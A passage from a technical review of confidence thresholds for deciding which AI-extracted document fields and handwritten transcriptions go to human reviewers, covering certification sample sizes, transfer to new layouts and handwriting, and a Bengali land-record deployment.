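Lonkar calculates that a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 accepted cases with no errors. At 70% coverage, getting the 299 accepted cases needed for a 1% limit means labeling about 427 cases. Planning for the minimum is also risky, because if the true error rate is 0.5%, well within the 1% limit, 299 cases will be free of errors only 22% of the time.

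The running example, with 70 errors among 7,000 accepted fields, would not pass either. Its observed error rate is exactly 1%, but certifying a 1% limit with 7,000 cases requires 56 errors or fewer.

The number of cases needed also depends on the bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that some systems use instead, would require 14,979 accepted cases with no errors to certify the same 1% limit.

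All these numbers assume independent cases. If the 299 fields come equally from 30 suppliers, and each supplier's fields are either all right or all wrong, the sample has only 30 independent observations. With no errors, it supports a limit of 9.5%, not 1%. Real errors are unlikely to cluster that completely, but if fields from the same supplier or document tend to be wrong together, a team relying on the guarantee should count suppliers or documents rather than fields. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration set, so it no longer holds after drift.

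### What certification costs in coverage

Brom and Weigang compared Learn then Test with the lowest threshold that looked good, using a 1% error limit and calibration samples of 1,000 cases:

| Model and language | Coverage, lowest threshold | Samples that missed the limit | Coverage, Learn then Test | Samples that missed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, fine-tuned, Portuguese | 95.3% | 41% | 85.1% | 1.9% |
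| Jev, Portuguese | 84.8% | 39% | 33.8% | 1.4% |
| Laya, English version, English | 50.3% | 53% | 5.6% | 1.1% |

The loss of automated answers was moderate for the fine-tuned model and very high for the other two. Jev's coarse scores explain part of its loss. In one half of the Portuguese data, 728 answers had a score of 1.00, and four of them (0.55%) were wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, four or fewer errors would still occur about 15% of the time, so this group could not be certified as meeting a 1% limit. Scores do not go above 1.00, so no stricter threshold exists and the pipeline would have to defer every answer.

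A related rule checks every threshold instead of stopping at the first failure. It accepted more cases on average than Learn then Test in 128 of 190 evaluations and fewer in none. It stayed within the 5% tolerance in the tests shown above, but it has no general guarantee of doing so. For a critical field, I would keep the guarantee and accept the lower coverage.

### Prediction sets control a different quantity

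Conformal prediction also offers a statistical guarantee, but it returns a set of possible answers instead of accepting or deferring one. With an error limit of 2%, at least 98% of the sets should contain the right answer. A pipeline can then accept cases whose set contains only one answer and send the rest to people.

Rombach and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this on photographed receipts. Their model labels each piece of text as a total, a date, a product name or one of about 20 other types. They recorded the model's raw score for each correct label on 100 calibration receipts and found the cut-off that 98% of these scores reached. For each piece of text on a new receipt, the set contains every label whose score reaches the cut-off.

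On 472 test receipts, 70% of the sets had one label, and 98.3% of those labels were right. The method does not guarantee a 2% limit on errors among these accepted cases, because its 98% guarantee applies to all sets together. Suppose 700 of 1,000 sets have one label and the other 300 have two. If the two-label sets always contain the right label, all 20 permitted errors can fall among the 700, for an accepted-case error rate of 2.9%. If only 300 sets had one label, the rate could be 6.7%.

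Tightening the error limit also quickly reduced the share of sets with a single label, to 8.4% at 1% and to zero at 0.5%. Even at 2%, 41% of receipts contained at least one piece of text whose correct label was missing from its set. The method only labels text that OCR has already read, so a total with a misread digit still counts as correct if the model labels it as a total.

Values such as names and amounts have no short list of possible answers, and a set of candidates leaves someone to choose among them. In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues therefore apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to single answers from language and vision-language models, much as Learn then Test does. They tested an error limit of 15% on two sets of general knowledge questions. With half the data used for calibration, the error rates among accepted answers were 14.2% and 12.6%. With only a tenth, they fell to 13.1%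 and 10.2%, because a smaller calibration set widens the bound and so requires a stricter threshold. These figures seem to be averages over many splits of the data, which do not show how often a single split exceeded the limit.

### A threshold from reviewer time

Sometimes the number of reviewers is fixed. If they can check 20% of cases, the pipeline sends them the lowest-scoring 20% and accepts the rest. This needs no labelled data or recalibration, and the workload is predictable, but nothing limits the error rate among accepted cases.

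dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, studied this arrangement for disaster managers who monitor tweets. Four language models sorted tweets from 16 sets of disaster messages and stated a confidence for each answer. People would then check the 20% with the lowest confidence. The study assumes that they correct every error they see, so any errors left must be among the other 80%. Dividing by 0.8 gives the accepted-case error rate:

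| Event and model | Wrong before review | Wrong after review | Wrong among accepted tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada wildfires, GPT-4o | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| India floods, GPT-4o | 13% | 6% | 8% |
| California earthquake, GPT-4o | 33% | 23% | 29% |
| Greece wildfires, Mistral 7B | 42% | 34% | 43% |

The same review budget left between about 1% and 43% of accepted tweets wrong. Part of this difference comes from the task, since the California and India tweets were sorted only by whether they were useful for humanitarian aid, while the others were sorted by type of information. But the error rates for California and India still differed by a factor of almost four, even though they shared a task and a model.

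Better confidence scores could not have removed all the errors in the California result. If 33% of answers are wrong and people check only 20%, at least 13% of all answers stay wrong, which is 16% of the accepted ones. For the Greek wildfires, using Mistral's confidence to choose tweets for review was hardly better than choosing them at random.

The researchers also tried giving the models a list of up to 100 classified tweets and asking which ones people should check. The models sometimes returned the wrong number of tweets, and their choices changed with the order of the list. Scoring each tweet separately was more reliable.

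A fixed number of reviews also causes a problem when volume rises. If reviewers can check 3,000 fields a day and 20,000 arrive instead of 10,000, the pipeline accepts 17,000 without review, even if many of the additional fields have low scores. Lonkar instead requires the threshold to satisfy both the error limits and a limit on reviewer time. If no threshold does, the system does not qualify for automatic processing. The organisation would then have to let cases wait, hire more reviewers or openly accept a higher error rate.

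### Separate thresholds for different fields

A single threshold applies the same cutoff to a supplier's name and an account number, although their error rates and the consequences of an error may differ. In the receipt study, the sets met the 98% target on average, but they contained the right label for 99.5% of product prices, 94.0% of subtotals and 93.1% of tips. Brom and Weigang found that, after temperature scaling, the overconfident version of Laya had an ECE of 0.045 overall but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Small groups inflate ECE somewhat, but probably not enough to explain that difference.

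The cost rule makes it easy to calculate a separate threshold for each type of field. If a review costs 1, the threshold is 0.50 for an error that costs 2 and 0.98 for one that costs 50. The scores still have to be accurate for each type, which may require recalibrating each type separately. Separate recalibration can also improve the ranking. If names scored 0.85 are right 96% of the time and amounts scored 0.90 are right 80% of the time, it ranks those names above those amounts, which a single increasing function applied to all scores cannot do.

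Separate error limits need much more data. Certifying a 1% limit for each of ten field types, with 95% confidence for each type alone, takes at least 299 accepted cases per type, or 2,990 in total. For 95% confidence that all ten limits hold at once, a simple correction reduces each test's allowed chance of failure from 5% to 0.5%. Each type then needs 528 accepted cases with no errors, or 5,280 in total.

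Thresholds are hardest to certify for rare fields. If a field appears on one page in 20, finding 299 examples takes about 5,980 pages, even if the pipeline accepts every example. A team can search for pages with that field, as long as those pages are representative of the ones it will receive. It can also combine fields that fail in similar ways and whose errors have similar consequences, but the limit then applies only to their average error rate. If errors in a rare field have serious consequences, as with a change of bank details, having people check every case may be cheaper than collecting enough labels to certify a threshold.

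## Testing whether confidence carries over to new document types and layouts

A threshold that works on familiar invoices may fail on a form the pipeline has never received. To test this, a team can train the confidence score and choose the threshold on familiar documents, then apply both unchanged to labelled documents of another type. It should report coverage, accepted-case error rate, AUROC and ECE together, since any one of them can be good while another is bad. It should also report the extractor's overall error rate, which shows how much the threshold helps. If 15% of accepted fields are wrong, that is a large improvement when 60% of all fields are wrong, but a very small one when 16% are.

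### From invoices to two unfamiliar forms

*VERDICT* contains probably the most detailed test of this kind for document extraction. Its extractor, Gemini 3 Flash, stays fixed throughout. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, receives the page and all the extracted values and returns the coordinates of a box around each value. A small neural network then estimates the probability that each value is right and the probability that its box is in the right place. A pipeline may extract the right amount but point a reviewer to the wrong part of the page, so the two probabilities can differ.

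The network uses four kinds of evidence from the locating step: the token probabilities of the coordinates, the small model's internal activations as it writes the coordinates, its visual features for the boxed area, and an OCR check. The OCR check measures how well the text inside the box matches the value and counts how many times that value appears on the page.

The developers trained the network on 8,840 documents from DocILE and KVP10k, a collection of business pages with widely varying fields. They tested it on other documents from the same collections and then, without refitting, on two new types: notices of large shareholdings from a dataset called FormNLU, and the foreign-agent registration forms in VRDU. They did this once with the small model as released (frozen) and once after fine-tuning it to locate values. With all four kinds of evidence, the results for value confidence were:

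| | Familiar documents | Shareholding notices | Registration forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields tested | 15,291 | 6,229 | 501 |
| Error rate, all fields | 40.0% | 22.8% | 13.6% |
| **Frozen model** | | | |
| AUROC | 0.914 | 0.622 | 0.793 |
| ECE | 0.039 | 0.308 | 0.481 |
| Coverage at 0.80 | 48% | 14% | 16% |
| Accepted-case error rate | 9.2% | 14.5% | 0.9% |
| **Fine-tuned model** | | | |
| AUROC | 0.940 | 0.611 | 0.783 |
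| ECE | 0.031 | 0.193 | 0.354 |
| Coverage at 0.80 | 52% | 45% | 23% |
| Accepted-case error rate | 7.3% | 16.5% | 3.0% |

The extractor was more accurate on both new types than on the familiar documents, but the confidence score became much less reliable. A team that checked only extraction accuracy would have missed this.

The confidence score failed differently on the two forms. On the registration forms, it kept much of its ability to rank correct values above wrong ones, but the scores were far too low. The fine-tuned model got 86% of the values right, but only 23% reached the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 would have raised coverage to 49%, with an error rate of 4.6% among accepted values.

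On the shareholding notices, no threshold worked well. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 increased the error rate from 16.5% to 18.1% with the fine-tuned model and from 14.5% to 22.3% with the frozen one. The 22.3% rate is almost the same as the error rate for all fields, so the frozen model's highest scores were nearly useless. Fine-tuning tripled coverage on the notices, but it did not improve the ranking, and the error rate at 0.80 rose.

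The same pattern appeared when the developers replaced Gemini with the less accurate Claude Haiku 4.5. AUROC was 0.956 on familiar documents, 0.692 on the notices and 0.753 on the registration forms.

These tests cover very few new layouts, though. The notices follow one fixed form and the registration forms come in three templates, so we cannot tell from the results which kind of failure to expect on a new supplier's invoice. Calibration on new forms was also unstable. Across five training runs that differed only in their random seed, the frozen model's ECE had a standard deviation of 0.10 on the notices, compared with 0.02 on familiar documents.

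### Which evidence survived the move

The internal activations were the most useful evidence on familiar documents but could be harmful on new ones. This was clearest for location confidence with the fine-tuned model:

| Evidence for location confidence | Familiar documents | Shareholding notices | Registration forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and OCR | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| All four kinds | 0.867 | 0.636 | 0.739 |

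A team that chose its evidence by AUROC on familiar documents would have picked the worse option for both new forms. At a threshold of 0.80, the version with all the evidence accepted 63% of the boxes on the notices, and 32% of those accepted boxes were in the wrong place. For value confidence, the two versions performed about equally well on the new forms.

*VERDICT* describes the signal in the activations as "displaced, not destroyed", meaning that the activations still contained the information but reading it required different weights. To test this, the developers fitted a simple linear model that predicted from the activations whether each box was right. Its AUROC on the notices was 0.493, no better than chance, when the weights were learned on familiar documents, and 0.911 when they were learned on some of the notices and tested on the others. The AUROC for the OCR evidence hardly changed,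 at 0.797 and 0.799.

This experiment covers only location confidence and does not prove that the displacement caused the loss, but it suggests that fine-tuning made the problem worse. With the frozen model, the gap was much smaller, with corresponding AUROCs for the activations of 0.846 and 0.917.

The developers also tried a version with no locating model. It searched for each value in the OCR text and estimated confidence from nine simple measurements, such as how closely the text matched and how often it appeared. On the notices, with a threshold of 0.50, it accepted 87% of values with a 15.4% error rate, while the full system accepted 74% with an 18.3% error rate. Both versions accepted wrong values for about 13% of all fields, but the simpler one sent half as many fields to reviewers. On the registration forms, however, it accepted only 3% of values at a threshold of 0.90, and 19% of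 those were wrong, so it was not reliably better.

When the frozen model was asked whether each value in the notices was correct, its yes-or-no answers, with no added training, had an AUROC of 0.655, compared with 0.622 for the full system. Both scores are weak, but the comparison shows how little of the training on invoices carried over.

A trained score may transfer poorly because it learns patterns specific to its own dataset. *VERDICT* ignores only capitalization and spacing when it compares values, so many correct readings in a different format probably count as errors. In one currency field, 688 of 1,263 extracted values did not appear verbatim on the page, perhaps because the extractor returned "USD" for a dollar sign. A network could learn that values in such fields are usually marked wrong, which would raise AUROC on invoices but would not help on shareholding notices. The paper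 does not report results by field, so this explanation is a guess.

Forms with several similar fields, such as multiple dates or names, were also harder. AUROC for those fields was 0.05 to 0.13 lower than for the others. This held on both familiar and new documents, so a new form with many similar fields deserves extra caution.

### An AUROC of 0.980 with 1% coverage

On the shareholding notices, the frozen model put only 117 of its 6,229 boxes (1.9%) in the right place, the least usable result in the experiment. Its location confidence nevertheless had an AUROC of 0.980, the highest in the experiment, and an ECE of 0.006.

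The AUROC and ECE figures can both be correct. AUROC depends only on whether the 117 correct boxes tend to score above the 6,112 wrong ones, and most did. ECE was low because the network scored almost every box near zero and almost every box was wrong. But at a threshold of 0.50, the pipeline accepted only 1% of the boxes, and 36% of those were wrong. At 0.80, coverage rounded to zero. Even with perfect scores, the pipeline could not have accepted more than 1.9% of the boxes without accepting wrong ones.

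### Recovery with labelled examples

The developers next continued training the network on a few labelled documents from each new type and tested it on other documents of that type. These AUROCs are for the fine-tuned model:

| New type | Labelled documents | Labelled fields | Location confidence | Value confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholding notices | 0 | 0 | 0.641 | 0.605 |
| | 10 | 117 | 0.905 | 0.799 |
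| | 375 | 4,376 | 0.971 | 0.960 |
| Registration forms | 0 | 0 | 0.675 | 0.841 |
| | 50 | 124 | 0.829 | 0.745 |
| | 140 | 358 | 0.871 | 0.769 |

Training on about 120 labelled fields produced roughly 80% of the improvement in location confidence that training on the full set did. Starting from the invoice-trained network worked better than training a new one on the same labels.

Value confidence recovered on the notices but got worse on the registration forms, probably because there were too few errors to learn from. At the overall error rate, 124 registration fields contain about 17 wrong values, compared with about 37 misplaced boxes. The test set was also small, with about 143 fields and perhaps 20 wrong values, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Still, 120 labels may not improve the score a team uses for routing.

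The amount of labeling depends on how many new layouts arrive. Ten labeled documents may be enough for a single high-volume form, but a company with 100 new suppliers might need 1,000 if each supplier's layout required its own labels. For location confidence, someone also has to mark the right place on the page. The recovery results include only AUROC, so it is unclear how many fields a system using the retrained score could accept at a given error limit.

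### From invoices to receipts

Kumar applied a confidence score trained on invoices to 828 fields from CORD receipts. The extraction prompt was adapted for receipts, but the classifier and its features stayed the same. AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.858, so the score kept most of its ability to rank correct fields above incorrect ones. This may be because the classifier relied heavily on OCR and on agreement between two readings, not on internal activations. But the receipts, extractor and matching rules all differ from those in the previous experiment, so the comparison is only suggestive.

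Most of the confidence score's miscalibration on receipts existed before the move from invoices. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.237 on receipts, compared with 0.199 on invoices before recalibration.

Recalibration lowered ECE on the receipts to 0.025. Kumar calls this "zero-shot", which normally means using no examples from the new task, but the recalibration used receipt labels. Kumar divided the fields into five parts and tested the recalibration on each part after fitting it on the other four, so each fit used about 660 labelled fields. Kumar suggests that about 165 are enough, but seems to have confused the size of the test part with the size of the fitting set. A simple logistic curve has only two numbers to fit, so 165 labels may well be enough, but the experiment did not test this.

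A stricter test would have used receipts to evaluate the recalibration fitted on invoices, where it had lowered ECE to 0.048. The paper does not report that result.

Recalibration also changes what an existing threshold does. The reported precision and F1 at a threshold of 0.50 make it possible to work out coverage:

| Receipt fields, threshold 0.50 | ECE | Coverage | Accepted-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
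| Before recalibration | 0.237 | 81% | 4.6% |
| After recalibration | 0.025 | 97% | 10.1% |

Accepting every field would have given an error rate of 11.4%, so after recalibration the old threshold barely lowered the error rate. The original scores were too low, which had made 0.50 stricter than it appeared. A team that recalibrates its scores therefore also has to choose a new threshold.

### Unfamiliar templates at the bank

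If no past page has a similar layout, the OCBC system checks a field's position against where that field usually appears across all past documents. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this adds little information for a new template. They argue that the score "degrades gracefully" because it can rely on other evidence, that the threshold sends doubtful values to people, and that a template becomes familiar after a few occurrences.

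None of their experiments tests this claim. They trained a separate classifier and built a separate index of past pages for each dataset, so they did not test a move to another document type. For DocILE, they mention grouping test documents by how often each layout appeared in training, but report no results for each group. About a quarter of the 500 test documents have layouts not seen in training, which would let them compare results on well over 1,000 fields without any new labels.

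In the analysis of the classifier, having few similar past pages lowered the score, which should reduce coverage on new templates. This is some indirect evidence that confidence carries over to new layouts, but it does not show how often the values still accepted are wrong. Suppose the system accepts 2,500 fields with 250 errors, which exactly meets a 10% limit. If 400 of those fields come from new layouts and 100 of them are wrong, the overall error rate is still acceptable, but the rate on new layouts is 25%.

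The way the system counts similar pages may also hide unfamiliar ones. It always retrieves the 50 closest pages and calculates an effective number of neighbours as

k = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the similarity of page i. If all 50 pages have a similarity of 0.95, k is 50. If they all have a similarity of 0.30, k is still 50, because the formula measures how evenly the similarities are distributed and not how high they are. The fallback that Jin and colleagues describe occurs when k is zero, which this formula would not produce unless the system also discarded poor matches. The classifier does receive the highest similarity as a separate feature, so it could still recognise a new layout, but only a test on such layouts would show whether it does.

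### Pages that belong to no known type

A page that fits none of a classifier's labels should get a low confidence score. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022) created two test sets for models trained on RVL-CDIP, a collection of old scanned pages from the tobacco industry. One contains mostly recent pages of known types, such as invoices and letters. The other contains types with no label, such as court filings and sheet music. The best of their six models fell from 93% accuracy on the original test pages to 79% on the recent ones.

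*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* repeated the test in 2026 with 13 trained models. Confidence separated the original test pages from unknown types fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.96. When recent pages of known types replaced the original ones, the AUROCs of five image classifiers fell to between 0.59 and 0.67. Their confidence had probably depended on whether a page looked like an old scan. AUROCs changed much less for models that read the text, and were about 0.84 to 0.87 with the recent pages. A team testing whether its pipeline rejects unknown types should therefore compare them with recent pages of known types, not with its original test set.

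The confidence scores were also too high. VGG-16, an older image classifier, had an average confidence of 0.93 on recent pages of known types but classified only 67% of them correctly. On pages that fit none of the available labels, its average confidence was still 0.88.

No threshold made the 13 models reliable at rejecting unknown types. When the threshold kept 95% of the recent pages of known types, even the best model accepted 59.5% of the pages of unknown types. Suppose 100 of 1,000 incoming pages are of unknown types. With that model, the pipeline would accept 855 of the 900 known pages and about 60 of the unknown ones, so about 6.5% of accepted pages would be wrong before counting mistakes on known types.

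Training on corrected labels improved the ranking. LayoutLMv3's AUROC in the harder test rose from 0.832 to 0.924. But corrected labels also tended to raise models' confidence on unknown types, though by less than on known ones. SigLIP 2, a general image-and-text model not trained on RVL-CDIP, reached an AUROC of 0.916, so specialised training is not always an advantage here.

In the dataset described in *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation* (2023), about 13% of the questions have no answer in the document. *ICDAR 2023 Competition on Document UnderstanDing of Everything (DUDE)* (2023) used this dataset to test models on unseen questions and subject areas. Models from 2023 are too old to indicate current error rates, but unanswerable questions are still worth including in a test, because an extractor must also either return a value or abstain when a new form lacks a field it is meant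 to extract.

### Choosing a repair

If confidence still ranks correct values above wrong ones, recalibration can take little labelled data, but the method matters. *VERDICT* reports that temperature scaling with 100 labelled fields lowered ECE in all eight tests on new forms, but it remained between 0.069 and 0.354. Temperature scaling moves scores towards or away from 0.5 but never across it. On the registration forms, the fine-tuned model scored about half the values below 0.5 although 86% of all values were right, so no temperature could correct those scores. Logistic or isotonic regression can raise them above 0.5.

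For a new document type, a sensible procedure is:

1. Send every field to people at first. Their corrections provide labels, although someone should recheck a sample against the page.
2. Collect at least 100 labelled fields from as many documents as possible, then calculate AUROC and the error rate at several thresholds. With 20 errors among 100 fields, AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05 to 0.07, enough to tell 0.60 from 0.85 but not 0.75 from 0.80.
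3. If the error rate falls clearly as the threshold rises, recalibrate the scores or choose a new threshold, and check the result on further documents. Certifying an error limit still takes the sample sizes given earlier.
4. If the error rate stays flat or rises, try another signal, such as an OCR match, or retrain the score with the new labels. Test it on documents that played no part in the retraining, and keep sending every field to people until the ranking improves.

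## Testing the threshold on new handwriting

A confidence threshold set on some clerks' pages may let through more errors on another clerk's, because the digits are shaped differently even when the form is the same.

### Similar characters and repeated habits

Many handwriting errors involve a few characters that look alike. *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025) describes a model for old Nepali manuscripts with a character error rate of 4.9%. Ten of its 80 characters account for 55.9% of the errors, and the model often confuses *ya* with *pa*, which look similar in handwriting. In the Bengali land records, the problem is digits. On a sample of 200 index pages, Claude Opus 5.5 got 49 record numbers wrong, 37 of them by misreading a single digit. Context is little help here, because 48317 is as plausible a plot number as 48377.

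Writers also repeat their habits. If a clerk writes 1 with a hook that makes it look like 7, the model may misread it throughout that clerk's register. So, as with templates, the number of clerks in a test matters more than the number of pages.

### Fluent text for illegible pages

When a model can't read a page, it may write something plausible instead. Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CHURRO*, checked 50 transcriptions of historical documents by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, and found major invented passages in 36% of them. The model recognised one 18th-century Dutch page as a letter but could not read it, and produced text such as "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter").

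They then fine-tuned the same model on about 97,000 historical pages and found no invented passages in a sample of 50, though the true rate could still be almost 6%. The test pages also came from the same collections as the training pages, so the result may not hold for handwriting from a new archive.

Larger models invent text too. *WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows a handwritten clinical note with a diagnosis of acute enteritis and inflamed lymph nodes. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the patient had diverticulitis and polyps, and added a drug and dose that were not on the page. A person who transcribed the same note put question marks where the writing was illegible. Question marks are much safer for routing because nobody would mistake them for a diagnosis.

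The paper also reports that 63% to 91% of the models' errors were "prior-driven", compared with 49% of people's. An error counts as prior-driven if a separate language model assigns a higher probability to the wrong text than to the right text, or if the text was added. But the gap comes mostly from tables and formulas. On free text, 67% of people's errors were prior-driven, and eight of the 18 models had a lower percentage. So the examples of invented text are better evidence of a difference between people and models than the overall percentages.

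### Whether confidence falls when the model is wrong

Neither study measured the models' confidence, so they don't show whether a threshold would have caught the invented text. The closest evidence comes from Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, who composed false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 from real handwriting and asked models to transcribe them. Ten open models replaced the wrong digit with the arithmetically correct one, giving 333 in this example, in 0.9% to 8.0% of readings. Nine of them did so clearly more often than their usual confusions between digits would explain. Claude Opus 5.5 did it in 1.2% of readings. When asked to read only the wrong digit, the open models mostly read it as written.

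For four models, the researchers also compared the probability of the written digit with that of a wrong one. When the arithmetic pointed to the wrong digit, the odds in favour of the written one typically fell by a factor of 300 to 40,000, depending on the model. The wrong digit became more probable than the written one in 5% to 15% of these images.

Suppose the written digit starts out 100 times as probable as the wrong one. If the odds then fall by a factor of 40,000, the wrong digit becomes 400 times as probable as the written one. Its probability is then above 0.99, so it would pass even a very strict threshold. The paper does not report the probabilities of the wrong digits, so how often this happens is unknown. Checking the arithmetic would not catch the error either, because the altered equation is true. Similarly, a model reading a handwritten invoice could correct a supplier's faulty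 addition, and the sum check would then pass.

Asking the model for the digit and then the whole equation in one reply exposed some of these changes. In up to 13.7% of replies where the arithmetic pointed to the wrong digit, the model reported the written digit correctly and then changed it in the equation. When the equation came first, the separate digit answer tended to repeat the equation's mistake. A pipeline could use the digit-first check for a few critical amounts.

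The evidence is mixed for ordinary misreadings. In the Nepali study, comparing the probabilities of the most likely characters flagged only about 27% of errors. In *CTC Transcription Alignment of the Bullinger Letters* (2025), which matches existing transcriptions to lines of historical handwriting, lines with higher character confidence were generally more accurate, except with one model on one of the two test subsets. Al-azzawi and colleagues decided against using model confidence to find faulty labels, partly because earlier studies had found that it did not consistently track error rates in text recognition.

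### The Bengali land-record system

The most detailed test of a threshold on new handwriting is the Bengali land-records study, by Munim, Ahmed and colleagues. The registers list who owns each holding and which plots belong to it, so one wrong digit can attach land to the wrong record. They contain personal data and may not leave government offices, which is why the system runs on a single workstation. It uses the same small model that invented text in the *CHURRO* test, here fine-tuned on land records. The system, now deployed for government use, works as follows:

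1. The model reads the page and drafts the record. The village, district and other location fields come from a catalogue instead, because clerks often wrote them inconsistently or left them out.
2. For each field, the software records the lowest probability of any token in the value, which ranks errors on these pages far better than the first token's probability.
3. If every field scores at least 0.99 and no validation rule raises a warning, for example about duplicate plot numbers, the page goes to a quick check. All other pages get a full review, field by field.
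4. In a quick check, the screen shows the scan next to an enlarged copy of the extracted values. The reviewer can approve them with a single keystroke or open the full editor.
5. A second person approves every record.

Munim and colleagues assigned whole villages to training, validation or testing. The test set for index pages, which list a record number and its plots, has 5,122 pages from 15 villages. They tested the 0.99 rule without the validation warnings. Those warnings can only send more pages to full review.

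### What the 0.99 rule accepts and defers

The rule sent 52.8% of index pages to the quick check. Of these 2,702 pages, 19 (0.7%) contained an error, compared with 13.2% of all pages. The remaining 97.2% of pages with errors went to full review.

Most pages in full review were already correct, though. Of the roughly 5,120 test pages, about 4,440 had no errors, and 2,683 of those went to the quick check. The other 1,760 or so made up 73% of the 2,420 pages sent to full review. Reviewing them still has some value, since operators in the timing study reviewed even these drafts faster than they could type the page.

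The same calculation for other thresholds shows how the balance changes:

| Threshold | Coverage | Accepted-case error rate | Villages with an error rate above 1% | Share of fully reviewed pages already correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 73.0% | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 55% |
| 0.98 | 62.7% | 1.0% | 7 of 15 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 52.8% | 0.7% | 5 of 15 | 73% |
| 0.995 | 40.5% | 0.3% | 3 of 15 | 78% |
| 0.999 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 1 of 15 | 85% |

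An error rate of 0.7% is below the 1% limit but narrowly fails the certification test described earlier. Certifying that limit with 95% confidence allows at most 18 errors in 2,702 accepted pages. The test also treats pages as independent. When the researchers resampled whole villages instead, the interval for the error rate was 0.2% to 1.3%.

### Differences between villages

The averages combine very different results from individual villages. Coverage ranged from 16.7% in one village to 87.6% in another, so the same threshold could leave reviewers with very different workloads. Every accepted page was correct in seven villages, 99.2% to 99.8% were correct in three others, and only 96.0% to 98.9% were correct in the remaining five.

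Some of this variation is chance. Three of those five villages had fewer than 60 accepted pages, so one error was enough to put each below 99%. But in 500 accepted pages, a village with a true error rate of 4% would have about 20 errors, compared with three or four at the average rate.

No rule in the study reached 99% in every village while accepting a useful share of pages. Munim and colleagues recommend starting each new village with a stricter threshold and auditing the pages that get only a quick check. The table supports this, although even at a threshold of 0.995, three villages were below 99%.

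### Moving a threshold from one set of villages to another

The researchers had chosen 0.99 after looking at pages that included some from the test villages. For a fairer test, they chose thresholds on 14 validation villages and applied them to the 15 test villages:

| How the threshold was chosen | Threshold | Coverage on test villages | Correct among accepted | Villages below 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
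| Lowest that reached 99% on validation | 0.965 | 70.2% | 98.7% | 7 of 15 |
| Lowest with a statistical bound of 1% error on validation | 0.989 | 54.5% | 99.2% | 5 of 15 |

The lower threshold missed its target on the new villages, while the bounded one met it on average. The safety margin reduced coverage by about 16 percentage points. The bound is a version of Learn then Test that compares 120 candidate thresholds and corrects for trying so many. With that correction, a threshold with no errors needs 775 accepted pages to pass, instead of 299.

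The validation villages also differed from the test villages. At a threshold of 0.99, the rule accepted 46.6% of validation pages with an error rate of 0.3%, compared with 52.8% and 0.7% on the test villages. The error rate among accepted pages roughly doubled, but coverage alone could have made the new villages look easier.

In another experiment, the researchers set a threshold for each test village using the other 14. The bounded method now accepted only 10.9% of pages, and none in seven villages. The test villages had 19 errors at a threshold of 0.99, which was too many for the method to accept that threshold, so it chose a much stricter one. The same method could therefore automate half the work or almost none of it, depending on which villages supplied the labels.

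Even a successful bound would not guarantee that every village meets the 99% target. If all 14 validation villages had met it, we could be 95% confident only that at most about 19% of similar villages would miss it.

### Why owner details almost never pass

The system also extracts full records, which include the owners' names, fathers' names and addresses as free text. Only 0.6% of these owner details reached the 0.99 confidence threshold, so almost every full record gets a full review. One reason is that the model got the whole text exactly right in only 31.3% of records, even though its character error rate was about 4%. Even a perfect confidence score would have let the system accept at most about 32% of records at a 1% error limit.

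The other reason is length. An owner text has about 150 characters, and one token below 0.99 confidence is enough to fail it. If each token independently had a 95% chance of reaching 0.99, a five-token number would pass 77% of the time, but a 100-token text only 0.6%. Real tokens are not independent, but these figures are close to the study's results of 75% for record numbers and 0.6% for owner details.

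Duan and Guo (2026), in *HistoRAG*, had the same problem with printed history books, where a passage of several hundred characters almost always contained a low-probability token. They scored each line separately, using the geometric mean of its token probabilities. A similar method for land records might score each name and address separately. This would let reviewers concentrate on the doubtful parts, but the Bengali study did not test it.

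Without owner details, the rule accepted 51.1% of full records, and 98.9% of those were correct. The rule accepted no records in one of the nine test villages for this task. In four of the other eight, fewer than 99% of the accepted records were correct.

### How far the Bengali results extend

All the pages come from one district, so the results may not carry over to other districts. The same clerks may also have written registers for several villages, in which case the model was trained on some of the handwriting in the test villages. Results could be worse for a clerk whose handwriting was not in the training data. Testing this would require knowing who wrote each page.

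The labels are transcriptions that staff typed during earlier digitisation, and nobody measured their error rate. Some of the 19 apparent errors may therefore be mistakes in the labels. Other errors may have gone uncounted because the label and the model's output contain the same mistake, which is a real possibility because the model was trained on the same kind of transcriptions.

The early look at test villages probably matters less, because the bounded threshold from the validation villages was 0.989, almost identical to the deployed one, and gave similar results.

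### Routing handwritten exam answers

Graders of handwritten exams also have to decide which automatic results to trust. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), a study of low-stakes quizzes, reports having no systematic method for this yet. When its text-reading systems or its graders disagree, people decide which is right.

Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, tried a different kind of confidence score. GPT-5 graded the work of 342 students on 19 rubric items each, and the researchers treated the teaching assistants' grades as correct. A statistical model then estimated each student's ability and each item's difficulty, and from these the probability *p* that the student would get the item right. The risk of accepting GPT-5's score *s*, on a scale from 0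 to 1, is

risk = |s − p|.

If GPT-5 gives full marks to a student with a 90% chance of success, the risk is 0.1. If the chance is 20%, the risk is 0.8 and a person should probably grade the answer. The system accepts a grade only if the risk is below one threshold and the score is above another, so answers that GPT-5 marks as wrong always go to a person.

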